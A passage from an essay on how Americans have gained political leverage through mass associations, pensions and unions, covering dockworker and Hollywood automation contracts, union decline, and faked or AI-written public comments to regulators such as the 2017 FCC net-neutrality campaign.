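The Legion was one of many American federations built from local chapters. Members met in a local post or lodge and elected its officers. The chapters belonged to state organisations, which belonged to a national body with its own elected leader. The largest federations had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters. With a dozen officers and committee heads in each, a federation of 15,000 chapters needed 180,000 volunteers every year just to run its chapters. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Skocpol estimates that 3 to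 5 per cent of American adults held leadership roles in the twenty largest federations in 1955.

People often joined these associations for company or help in hard times and got involved in politics later. They learned to chair a meeting, keep accounts and argue with people they disagreed with. A factory worker could become an officer in the same lodge as a bank manager. When an association's national leaders wanted something from Congress, they already had organised voters in nearly every district.

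From the 1960s, people who wanted to change policy had less need for a large network of organisers. Skocpol compares Frances Willard, who travelled the country in the nineteenth century to recruit organisers for her temperance union, with Marian Wright Edelman, who founded the Children's Defense Fund in 1973. Edelman raised money from foundations and hired researchers and lobbyists. John Gardner used a few large donations to start a mailing list for Common Cause, which campaigns for cleaner government.

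Each of these methods replaced something that members had supplied. Grants and mass mailings raised money more easily than small dues from millions of people. The federal government now regulated much more of the economy and society, so groups needed lawyers and experts to deal with its agencies, and it made sense to base them in Washington. Gordon-Farleigh (2023), in *The Advocacy Implosion*, a review of Skocpol's book on the subject, adds that donations to foundations were tax-deductible. So the public was indirectly paying for groups that could set their aims without consulting it.

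Paid staff replaced members' work inside the association, which weakened members' influence over their own leaders. A lodge whose members stopped coming had no officers and soon no money. A donor who disagrees with an advocacy group can stop sending cheques, but the group can ask someone else for money. Supporters therefore have very little influence on the group, even though it may have as much influence on Congress as before, or more. AI that can write the letters and research reports might let such groups do without some of their staff too.

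### Who still joins

The long decline of the older associations is clear from their own membership counts, which are rough but show the scale.

| Association | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Freemasons | 4.1 million (1959) | Under 0.9 million (early 2020s) |
| Parent-teacher associations (PTA) | 12 million (early 1960s) | 7 million (mid-1990s) |
| Elks | 1.6 million (late 1970s) | About 0.8 million (early 2020s) |
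| American Legion | 3.3 million (1946) | About 1.6 million (early 2020s) |
| Sierra Club | About 15,000 (1960) | Over 500,000 (1990) |

The American population almost doubled between 1959 and the early 2020s, so Masonic membership fell by nearly nine tenths relative to it.

The political scientist Robert Putnam made this decline famous in *Bowling Alone*, a 1995 essay that he expanded into a book in 2000. Between 1980 and 1993, the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10 per cent, but the number bowling in leagues fell by 40 per cent. The share of Americans who had attended a public meeting on town or school affairs in the past year fell from 22 per cent in 1973 to 13 per cent in 1993. Putnam mainly blamed the passing of an unusually active generation, along with television, longer commutes and time pressure.

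In Putnam's account, people stopped taking part in associations, while Skocpol puts more weight on ambitious organisers who no longer needed them to. Putnam's account seems more convincing for lodges such as the Elks, which never found a substitute for members and would have been glad of more. Skocpol's better explains why the groups founded in the 1970s had so few branches from the start.

Levine and Galston (1997), in *America's Civic Condition*, found that most types of group, including sports leagues and youth organisations, had kept a stable membership since 1972. Unions and fraternal societies had lost millions of members, but professional associations had gained about as many. Mailing-list groups could also be active locally. The Sierra Club's Los Angeles chapter, for example, once organised 39 events in a single weekend.

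The figures on education support Skocpol's main worry. People who had finished high school but not gone to college had become about 32 per cent less likely to join any association. Fewer Americans were also serving as officers or on committees. Professional associations can't make up for this, because they don't help people outside the profession. A society of surgeons, for example, does nothing for hospital porters.

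Volunteering has held up better than lodge membership. According to the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering, 28.3 per cent of Americans aged 16 and over volunteered through an organisation in the year to September 2023. That was up from 23.2 per cent two years earlier, during the pandemic, but still below the 30 per cent of 2019. The volunteers gave just under 5 billion hours, compared with about 6.9 billion in 2017. More than half of Americans also helped their neighbours informally. Volunteers at a food bank do useful work, but they usually have no vote on who runs it or what it asks of the mayor.

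### What the old associations excluded and the new ones won

Many of the old federations excluded much of the population. The Elks barred Black members until 1973 and women until 1995. Black Americans and women built large federations of their own, but the most powerful associations often spoke for white men while claiming to speak for the community. Skocpol acknowledges this and doesn't want to bring the old system back. Many young people refused to join groups with that history, so part of the decline was deserved.

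The number of national associations also rose, from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990. Groups concerned with social welfare and public affairs grew from 6 to 17 per cent of the total, or from roughly 360 to 3,900. Business associations fell from 42 to 18 per cent of the total, though their number rose from about 2,500 to 4,100. Feminists, environmentalists and disabled people had far more organisations representing them in 1990 than in 1960.

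Professional groups won important laws too. Common Cause lobbied hard for the campaign finance law of 1974, and environmental lawyers sued to make the government enforce its pollution rules. The political scientist Jeffrey Berry, whose work Skocpol discusses, found that citizen groups increasingly beat business in Congress. This is strong evidence that an association can have influence without active members.

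Some of the best-known victories also had a mass following. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act that December. Paid lawyers won the 1954 case that ended legal school segregation, but local branches of the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, had helped recruit the plaintiffs. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, had chapters across the country when Congress pushed the states in 1984 to raise the drinking age.

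Berry also found that as the citizen groups gained attention, unions and other groups that spoke for blue-collar workers got less of it. Liberal groups became less likely to join campaigns for redistribution and more likely to pursue causes that appealed to their middle-class donors. The GI Bill, which paid for millions of working-class men to study, had a conservative sponsor with a mass membership. A group funded by foundation grants can support a law like that out of conviction, but its income doesn't depend on doing so.

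### Retired Americans

Pensioners are probably the best counterexample to the claim that people lose influence when nobody needs their work. Most retired Americans have no job to strike from and are too old for the army, yet politicians are famously afraid of them.

Older Americans weren't always so powerful. In 1959 about 35 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over were poor, compared with roughly one in ten in recent years. Andrea Campbell, a political scientist, argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the federal pension, turned older people into a political force by giving them enough money and free time to take part in politics and a strong reason to pay attention. It also gave parties and lobby groups an obvious set of people to organise. Richer people usually take part in politics more than poorer people, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more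 likely than richer ones to act over Social Security, because they depended on it most.

Defenders of Social Security have often won. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp benefit cuts for people who retired early, and after a flood of complaints the Senate voted 96 to 0 against them. President George W. Bush's 2005 plan to let workers put part of their payroll taxes into private accounts never reached a vote.

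AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, opposed Bush's plan. It has about 38 million members, more than ten times the Legion's peak membership. Anyone over 50 can join for a small fee, and most members do little more than read the magazine and use the discounts. AARP earns far more from licensing its name, largely to a health insurer, than from dues. It is in many ways the kind of staff-run organisation Skocpol describes, and it has great influence.

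That influence has limits, as AARP learned in 1989. It had backed a law that expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged better-off pensioners up to $800 a year to pay for it. Many pensioners were furious. In Chicago a crowd surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, a congressman who had helped to pass the law, and he fled on foot. Congress repealed most of the law that November, over AARP's objections. This suggests that AARP's power in Congress depends heavily on the power of pensioners themselves.

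Votes are the most obvious basis of older Americans' power. In the 2024 election, about 75 per cent of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The law protects their benefits less than many people assume. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them. In 1983 Congress raised the pension age from 65 to 67, but only for people then aged 45 or younger, who did not yet see themselves as pensioners.

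Russia's pensioners had less protection in 2018, when their government announced higher pension ages during the football World Cup in Russia. Protests spread and President Putin's approval ratings fell. He reduced the increase for women from eight years to five but otherwise went ahead with the reform, and Russians had no realistic way to vote him out.

American pensioners also have a moral claim based on work. They paid payroll taxes for decades, and Roosevelt designed the system that way so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no politician could take them away. Younger workers support the programme because they expect to retire too, and because many would otherwise have to support their parents. Campbell contrasts pensioners with people on cash welfare, who were poorer, fewer and much less likely to vote. Many Americans thought welfare recipients had not earned their benefits,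 and in 1996 Congress ended their guarantee of cash aid.

People whose jobs disappeared because of AI might at first look more like pensioners than welfare recipients, since most would have paid taxes for years. Their children might never have had a job, and would have to base their claim on citizenship alone. Still, displaced workers and their children would have far more votes than welfare recipients do. Funding their benefits would be a harder problem, because Social Security gets about nine tenths of its income from taxes on current workers' wages. A country where few people worked would have to pay its pensioners, and everyone else, from some other source.

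## Dockworkers and screenwriters who bargained over automation

Some unions have bargained over automation while their members could still halt work by striking. In 1960, dockworkers on the American Pacific coast sold their employers the right to use machines. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly to limit what studios could do with AI.

### The Pacific coast agreement of 1960

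In the 1950s dockworkers still moved most cargo piece by piece, and a ship could spend a week in port. On the Pacific coast they belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), which had won rules that kept more of them employed by limiting the size of each load and setting a minimum number of men for each gang. Dockworkers sometimes unpacked cargo that had arrived on pallets and stacked it again before loading it. In some gangs, four men worked while four rested.

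The union gave up most of these rules on 18 October 1960. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could bring in labour-saving machines, decide the size of most new kinds of load and stop hiring men they didn't need. A basic gang for general cargo would have eight men, or nine in ports that used a gang boss, and a few more when the men had to move the cargo by hand. If the two sides couldn't agree on how many men a new method needed, the employer could use its own number until an arbitrator ruled. The union kept its safety rules and a ban on overloading any worker.

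In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. Part of the fund guaranteed members a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their hours, but not if a fall in trade did. The rest paid for benefits such as early retirement. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years could collect $7,920, more than a typical American family earned in a year.

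The employers were also paying for uninterrupted work. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, a rate of almost $5 million a year.

Only "fully registered" dockworkers and clerks who were already registered in 1960 could benefit from the fund. Junior and casual workers got nothing from it, although machines threatened their jobs first. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history page with an interview with a former union officer, describes the deal as submission to a speed-up that also divided the workforce into ranks. The agreement banned speed-ups, but it also required men to keep working while they disputed an order, so the ban may have been weaker in practice.

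Harry Bridges, the president of the dockworkers' union, expected employers to bring in the machines whatever the union did. If he was right, waiting to bargain would only have reduced what employers would pay for the union's agreement.

### What containers did to the docks

At first the union's concession seemed to do it no harm. Trade with Asia grew, the Vietnam War sent huge amounts of military cargo through Pacific ports, and the income guarantee went unused. In 1966 the two sides distributed the money left in that part of the fund, about $13 million, among the fully registered men.

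Containers then changed the work far more than the machines of 1960 had. A crane could lift in one move what a gang had taken hours to load, and people in inland warehouses could pack the containers. Employers also began to hire skilled crane drivers permanently instead of through the union's hiring hall, which had shared work among members since the 1930s. In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers went on strike, largely over mechanisation. The strike closed the Pacific ports for 134 days in total, interrupted when a court ordered the dockworkers back to work. They returned in February 1972 with a new contract, as Congress was passing a law to force the dispute into arbitration.

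Employment fell most in the old Atlantic ports. Employers in Manhattan hired dockworkers for about 1.4 million days of work in 1963–64 and for fewer than 130,000 twelve years later. Much of the cargo had moved across the harbour to New Jersey, where there was room for containers. San Francisco lost most of its cargo to Oakland in the same way. The Pacific coast as a whole did better. By 2023 its dockworkers' contract covered about 22,000 people, including part-time workers. Together they handled many times as much cargo as the coast's dockworkers had in 1960.

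Air Freight News (2023) credits the 1960 agreement for this, and argues that Atlantic and Gulf ports gained less because their unions resisted. But Pacific ports are closer to Asia, and would have gained from the growth in Asian trade under almost any contract. Container shipping had started in New Jersey in 1956, so the unions' resistance can't have been very effective.

The dockworkers who remained were powerful. In 2002 employers locked them out for ten days in a dispute over computers that would replace some clerks' work. The lockout ended when President Bush got a court order that reopened the ports. The union accepted the technology, but the clerks got guaranteed work until they retired, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win*. Pensions rose by almost 60 per cent and basic wages by almost 11 per cent.

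The union has found it much harder to win back what it traded away. When dockworkers opposed driverless vehicles at a Los Angeles terminal in 2019, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) defended the employers by citing the 1960 agreement. In 2023 union branches in southern California wanted more workers on certain machines to make up for earlier concessions on automation. According to S&P Global, the union won a $70 million bonus for working through the pandemic, but on automation it got little more than a rule on the number of mechanics at automated terminals.

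### A royalty on every ton

Dockworkers on the Atlantic coast belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which accepted containers in exchange for payments based on tonnage. In November 1960, a month after the Pacific agreement, an arbitration board in New York ruled that employers must pay between 35 cents and $1 for each ton of cargo that people outside the union had packed into containers. The money compensated dockworkers for work they no longer did.

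Employers still pay this royalty, and the union has added others. The current *Master Contract* (2026) of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers, includes three royalties of $1 a ton, which began in 1960, 1971 and 1977. Two of them top up dockworkers' wages and the third helps pay for their health care. Inflation has cut the value of the original dollar by about nine tenths, but tonnage has grown greatly.

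One advantage of a royalty over the Pacific fund is that the union doesn't have to guess in advance how much a machine will be worth. A royalty also pays people who joined decades after the deal. But employers owe it only under a contract that expires every few years, so the union has to keep enough bargaining power to renew it.

### The port strike of 2024

The ILA went on strike from 1 to 3 October 2024, its first strike along the whole coast since 1977. The contract covers about 45,000 dockworkers at three dozen ports from Maine to Texas. Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* reports that shipping prices jumped and cargo piled up.

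Forecasts of the strike's cost varied widely. The Conference Board, a business research group, expected a loss of about $540 million a day, while JPMorgan analysts expected up to $4.5 billion. The higher figure is hard to believe as a permanent loss from a three-day strike, because most of the delayed cargo still arrived.

The employers' last offer before the strike was a rise of nearly 50 per cent over six years. They settled for 62 per cent, which takes the top basic wage from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. The gap between the offer and the settlement is about $4.50 an hour, or very roughly $400 million a year for 45,000 full-time workers. Even by the lower estimate, one day of the strike would have cost the country more than that. Most of the cost fell on importers, exporters and their customers, who could press the government to get the ports open. The White House in turn pressed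 the employers to raise their offer, with a presidential election five weeks away.

The striking dockworkers returned to work before their union and employers had settled the dispute over automation. The two sides reached an agreement on automation in January 2025, after Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly backed the union. Members approved the contract with nearly 99 per cent of the vote (Fortune, 2025), and it runs until 30 September 2030.

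### Keeping a person on every crane

The dockworkers' contract requires that, during its term, there be "no fully-automated terminals developed and no fully-automated container handling equipment used". It defines fully automated as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban does not cover machines that need even a little human interaction.

Employers can introduce partial automation, but only after a long procedure:

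1. The employer describes the technology and proposes how many people will work with it. It can't buy the equipment yet.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree.
3. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days.
4. If the committee fails, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

Each step can take longer if both sides agree. An operator that breaks the rules may have to pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. That is a small sum for a large terminal, but the union can also stop work if the operator refuses to admit the violation.

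The rules on cranes are stricter. Nobody may remotely operate the cranes that load and unload ships. Employers may use remote control for new cranes that stack containers in the yard, but a union member must control the movements. When a terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time, each of these yard cranes needs its own operator.

Harold Daggett, the union's president, called the result "full protections against automation", The Maritime Executive reports. The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, so it got less than it asked for. The previous contract also banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023). The main gain seems to be guaranteed jobs alongside partly automated machines, which Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* also emphasises.

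The crane rules protect the union's bargaining power as well as its members' jobs. They keep a person in control of each crane, so the union can still stop the port when the contract expires in 2030. A contract that gave every current member a lifetime income in exchange for full automation might be better for those members, but it would leave the union with no labor to withhold.

New York's newspaper printers made almost exactly that trade in 1974, letting the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* replace typesetting machines with computers in return for guaranteed jobs until retirement. The papers kept their promise. The printers gradually retired, and their national union, one of the oldest in the country, merged into a larger one in 1986.

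Employers can prepare for 2030 too. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach already have automated terminals. Labor Notes reports that autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators at the Long Beach Container Terminal. People still secure containers and repair machines there, so for now a strike could close it. If robots become able to do those jobs too, Pacific terminals could eventually keep running through an East Coast strike and take some of that coast's cargo.

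### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

Film and television writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. Actors, represented by SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July and struck for 118 days. The dockworkers needed only three days to win a large pay rise. Studios had finished programmes to release, old ones to show and foreign productions to buy, so viewers hardly noticed the first weeks. The writers alone could not stop productions that already had scripts, but few productions could film without actors.

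According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train it on members' scripts. The studios at first offered only a yearly meeting about technology. The WGA (2023) says the studios refused to engage on most issues until the strike.

The contract that ended the strike has a new article on generative AI (WGA, 2023). It starts from the premise that AI is not a person and therefore can't be a writer. Text that AI produces does not count as "literary material", the legal term for what writers are paid to write. The rule is mainly about money, because studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one. Without the rule, a studio could have asked AI for a bad first draft and hired a writer cheaply to fix it.

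In one of the contract's examples, a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus the extra fee for writing one without any source material. It must also tell the writer that AI produced the draft, and the draft can't reduce the writer's credit. If a second writer then revises the first writer's version, that counts as an ordinary rewrite.

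Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to. It can require them to use plagiarism checkers, because those don't write anything.

| | Demand in 2023 | Contract of 2023 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | AI can't write or rewrite scripts | Studios may give writers AI text, but it doesn't count as a writer's work | None |
| Source material | AI text can't be source material | AI text can't reduce a writer's pay or credit | None |
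| Training | No training on members' scripts | Each side reserves its legal rights | Studios must report and discuss some licences |

The AI article removes most of the saving from using AI for a first draft, but it doesn't set a minimum number of writers a studio must hire. A writer who used AI with permission might do the work of three, and every page would still count as the writer's own. The 2023 contract also requires between three and six writers for most television writing rooms, which offers some protection against that and may save more jobs than the AI article does.

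The writers' clearest failure was on AI training. Their contract leaves them free to argue that training on their scripts is illegal, but, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out, it doesn't settle whether it is. This affects their bargaining power because a model trained on thousands of scripts could eventually make them easier to replace.

The actors' contract of 2023 dealt mainly with digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. Studios generally needed a performer's consent to create or use one, with exceptions such as dubbing a performance into another language. For "synthetics", invented performers who resemble no identifiable person, studios only had to notify the union and bargain. Of the members who voted, 78 per cent approved the deal, on a turnout of 38 per cent (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Support was much weaker than among the dockworkers, although some opponents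 may have objected to other terms of the contract.

### The contracts of 2026

Neither union went on strike when these contracts expired in 2026. The writers were in a weaker position because the industry was making fewer programmes. The guild reported 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one. The strikes had interrupted production, and streaming companies had decided they were spending too much, so there is little reason to blame AI for most of the fall.

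With fewer members working, the guild's health fund was running short of money, and the WGA (2026) made the fund a priority. The studios agreed to contribute an extra $280 million over four years. Members will pay higher premiums and need to earn more to qualify for coverage. Most minimum pay rates will rise by about 11 per cent over the four years, probably less than inflation if it stays near its late-2026 rate. Still, 90 per cent of those voting approved the contract.

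The only new AI clause in the text published by the WGA (2026) requires a studio to notify the guild if it licenses members' scripts for AI training, and to discuss the licence on request, "including remuneration, if any". The duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to report this under the clause, though it would still have to discuss its use of AI at the twice-yearly meetings agreed in 2023.

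Actors won more, but they did not get the "Tilly Tax" they had expected to propose. People in Hollywood named it after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer who attracted a lot of publicity in 2025. A studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid the union what a human actor would have cost. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studios rejected the idea because they were not yet using synthetic performers. That reason is odd, since the tax would have cost them nothing until they did, and it suggests that they wanted to keep the option.

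Studios accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances". According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios state that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A studio must show that the synthetic performer adds value over a digital replica of a real actor as well as over the actor in person. This helps actors because studios need an actor's consent to use a replica and must pay for it.

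The two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. A studio could argue that a synthetic performer adds value by being cheaper, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether that counts. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the uncertainty will deter studios because an arbitrator could award more than an actor's normal fee. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is inconvenient for a production that has already booked a studio. The deterrent will weaken if arbitrators start to rule for the studios.

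Another clause protects the actors' ability to strike. During a strike, studios can't use a performer's digital replica when the use would require consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without this clause, a studio could build up replicas between strikes and use them to keep filming, much as the British government built up coal before the miners' strike of 1984. The clause doesn't cover synthetics, because they are not replicas. Strikes also usually start after a contract has expired. American employers must then generally keep most of the old terms in force, but only until negotiations reach a deadlock, so the protection could lapse in a long strike.

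TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* describes the rules on synthetics as one of the contract's big additions. There is still little evidence on whether any of the AI clauses work. The Writers Guild's magazine, *Written By*, reports that the guild has held the meetings about AI that its 2023 contract required. The guild's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page, updated in November, lists lobbying, letters to studios and court briefs, but no arbitration over the AI clauses. Studios may be obeying the clauses, writers may not know when a draft came from AI, or the technology may not have been good enough until recently to tempt studios into breaking the rules.

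The writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030, the actors' on 30 June and the Atlantic dockworkers' on 30 September. If AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider quite possible, the writers will negotiate their next contract from a very different position. AI may take longer to replace the dockworkers, since their work is physical.

### The decline of union membership

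Few American workers have a union that could negotiate clauses like these. The share of employees who belong to a union fell from 20.1 per cent in 1983, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its current series, to 10.0 per cent in 2025. About 6 per cent of private-sector employees are members, compared with about a third of government employees.

Union density has also halved across the OECD, from an average of 30 per cent in 1985 to about 15 per cent in recent years. But about two thirds of Danish and Swedish employees belong to unions, partly because unions there help run unemployment insurance. In France, an even smaller share of employees belongs to unions than in the United States, but the agreements French unions negotiate cover nearly all employees.

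People usually blame the decline on some combination of four causes:

- Industry mix: employment moved from factories, where unions were strong, to shops, offices and restaurants, where they were weak.
- Trade: imports closed many unionised factories, and the threat to move production abroad made unions elsewhere more cautious.
- Law: a 1947 act let American states ban contracts that require every worker to pay union fees, and penalties for illegally firing union supporters are small.
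- Employer resistance: companies hire consultants to defeat union campaigns, and delay the first contract when a union wins.

The share of American factory workers in unions fell from 28 per cent in 1983 to about 8 per cent in recent years, so the changing mix of industries can't fully explain the unions' decline. Trade may explain part of the fall in manufacturing, if unionised factories closed first.

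Canada is a good test of the other two causes. Its industries and technology are similar to those of the United States, and it trades even more relative to its size. Its union density was close to the American figure in the early 1960s and is now about 30 per cent. Canadian law makes it easier to form a union and harder for an employer to delay the process. This suggests that law and employer resistance matter a lot, although density in Canada's private sector has also fallen, to about 15 per cent.

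Automation probably contributed, since factories needed fewer workers, but it doesn't explain the difference between Canada and the United States. This is mildly encouraging for unions facing AI, because governments can change labour law. It also means that many American workers lost the ability to bargain while employers still needed them, and will have no contract to protect them if that need disappears.

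### Why American unions disagree about AI

Unions with bargaining power disagree about how to use it. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, attributes much of the disagreement to data centres. Construction spending on them reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. Without data centres, private spending on non-residential construction in June would have been nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. For electricians in northern Virginia, the boom has brought longer hours and hundreds of new apprentices.

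Construction unions have therefore fought proposals to pause or slow the building of data centres. In March their national federation announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers, and in April it signed a labour agreement for a large OpenAI and Oracle site in Michigan.

Office workers stand to lose much more from the AI that data centres run than they gain from the centres themselves. In August an official of the Virginia electricians' union defended data centres in the *New York Times*. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in September that unions should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. In October the writers' and actors' unions joined musicians and directors in a court brief against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

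The division isn't simply between manual and office workers. The American Federation of Teachers has worked with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president, Randi Weingarten, doesn't support a national pause on data centres. Many union members also depend on the stock market for their retirement, and AI companies have driven up share prices.

Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and Mills Rodrigo thinks divided unions are missing a chance to lead that opposition. That seems tactically right, but it asks a lot of the electricians. AI companies need them now, but could give the work to non-union contractors if they refused it. The electricians could demand protections for office workers as a condition of building, as British railwaymen once refused to move coal in support of the miners. But American law restricts strikes in support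 of other companies' workers, and a union would find it hard to justify to its members giving up the best work they have had in decades.

### Bargaining rights and vetoes

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, argues that workers are best placed to know how AI affects their jobs, but need unions to turn that knowledge into protection. The institute, a think tank close to the unions, produced the paper's proposals with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation. The paper notes that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs to AI.

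Its proposals include the PRO Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate never voted on. The bill would fine companies that illegally fire union supporters, and would send a company and its union to arbitration if they could not agree on a first contract. It would also ban employers from permanently replacing strikers. Congress drafted that ban with human strikebreakers in mind, so courts might have to decide whether it covers a company that gives strikers' work to AI.

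The PRO Act would mainly help more workers reach the point where they could negotiate a contract that restricts automation. It wouldn't give unions a veto over technology. Under current law, employers usually have to bargain over the effects of automation, such as severance pay, but it is less clear when they have to bargain over the decision to automate. Even when they must, they can generally go ahead once talks reach a deadlock, unless a contract prevents it.

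Employers and many economists oppose a union veto because most of the cost falls on other people. If a port keeps workers it doesn't need, everyone who buys imported goods pays a little more, including many people who earn far less than a dockworker. A veto also protects people who already have jobs, much as the 1960 agreement protected only registered men. If unions had blocked every labour-saving machine since 1800, nearly everyone would be much poorer.

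This is a strong argument against a permanent veto, but it assumes that the technology works and that the people it displaces will find other jobs. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey found that automated ports cost less to operate than conventional ones but were 7 to 15 per cent less productive. Displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move to if AI could do most of them.

The strength of a veto also depends on how much of the industry the union covers. Ships bound for New York can't easily avoid union dockworkers, because nearly every port on the coast uses them. But a film company that never signed the writers' contract can use AI to write its scripts and sell the films to the same viewers. If its films were good and cheap enough, the studios that signed would lose business to it, and union writers would lose work even if no one broke the contract.

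Germany gives workers a narrower kind of veto. An employer with an elected works council needs the council's agreement, or an arbitration board's ruling, before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The rule covers many AI systems because they record what their users do. The council can't forbid automation as such, but it can often delay a system until the employer agrees to terms. Because the right comes from law, it doesn't expire with a contract, and workers don't have to threaten a strike to use it.

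## Public comments written by machines

An association that can't call a strike can still show officials how many people care about a decision. Its members write letters or fill a hearing, which gives officials some idea of how voters may react. Many American associations had already moved this work from branches to paid staff with mailing lists. Now that AI can write the letters too, officials may learn very little from the number they receive.

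### Why numbers persuade officials

Economists call an action a costly signal when it takes enough effort that only people who care would bother. A letter that takes an evening to write shows that its writer thought the issue was worth an evening. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort". He worries that officials won't know what matters to the public once AI reduces that effort to zero.

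A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much an official could lose. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that opposition to a rule is widespread and an 80 per cent chance that it comes from a few companies. If every comment takes an evening, a flood of comments arrives in 80 per cent of the cases where opposition is widespread, but in only 2 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that opposition is widespread, given a flood, is

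(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 91%

Now suppose comments cost almost nothing. A flood arrives in 90 per cent of the cases where opposition is widespread, but also in 60 per cent of the others, because a single company can pay for one. The same flood now implies

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

The regulator started at 20 per cent and has learned very little. This is worst for people with a real grievance, who may still spend their evenings writing comments. Nothing has replaced their effort, but the regulator can no longer recognise it.

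Effort was always an imperfect measure of how strongly people feel, because a retired homeowner can spare an evening more easily than a nurse with small children can. Spending is also a signal, and a regulator who knew that a company had paid for a flood of comments would learn that the company cared about the rule.

### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

People were faking public comments in large numbers before modern language models existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. Arbel (2021) reports that the commission received a record 22 million-plus comments, and that the New York attorney general's office later found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

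The broadband industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents per comment. One comment supporting repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier.

Marketing firms known as lead generators did the work, impersonating millions of real people. Three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The New York attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud and, according to Law&Crime, did not find that they had broken state law.

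The other side had fakes too. A single college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million comments under invented names.

The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines. The New York investigators wrote that many of the industry's comments had given the repeal "cover" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). The comments probably didn't decide the vote. The Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules when the FCC adopted them in 2015, and the commission said it had not relied on comments without substance.

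The genuine comments had even less effect. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and found about 800,000 distinct comments, 99.7 per cent of which opposed repeal. This was the best evidence of public opinion in the record, but the commissioners voted for repeal anyway. Presidents appoint them, so commenters could not vote them out. A Democratic majority restored the rules in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

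Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators had caught the scheme because it was fairly crude. They warned that AI was making it possible to produce convincing comments on the same scale.

### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers a target for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 per cent of sales in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

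Most items before the agency attract fewer than ten comments, but more than 20,000 emails arrived opposing these rules. The board voted 7–5 against them on 6 June 2025 and sent them back to a committee.

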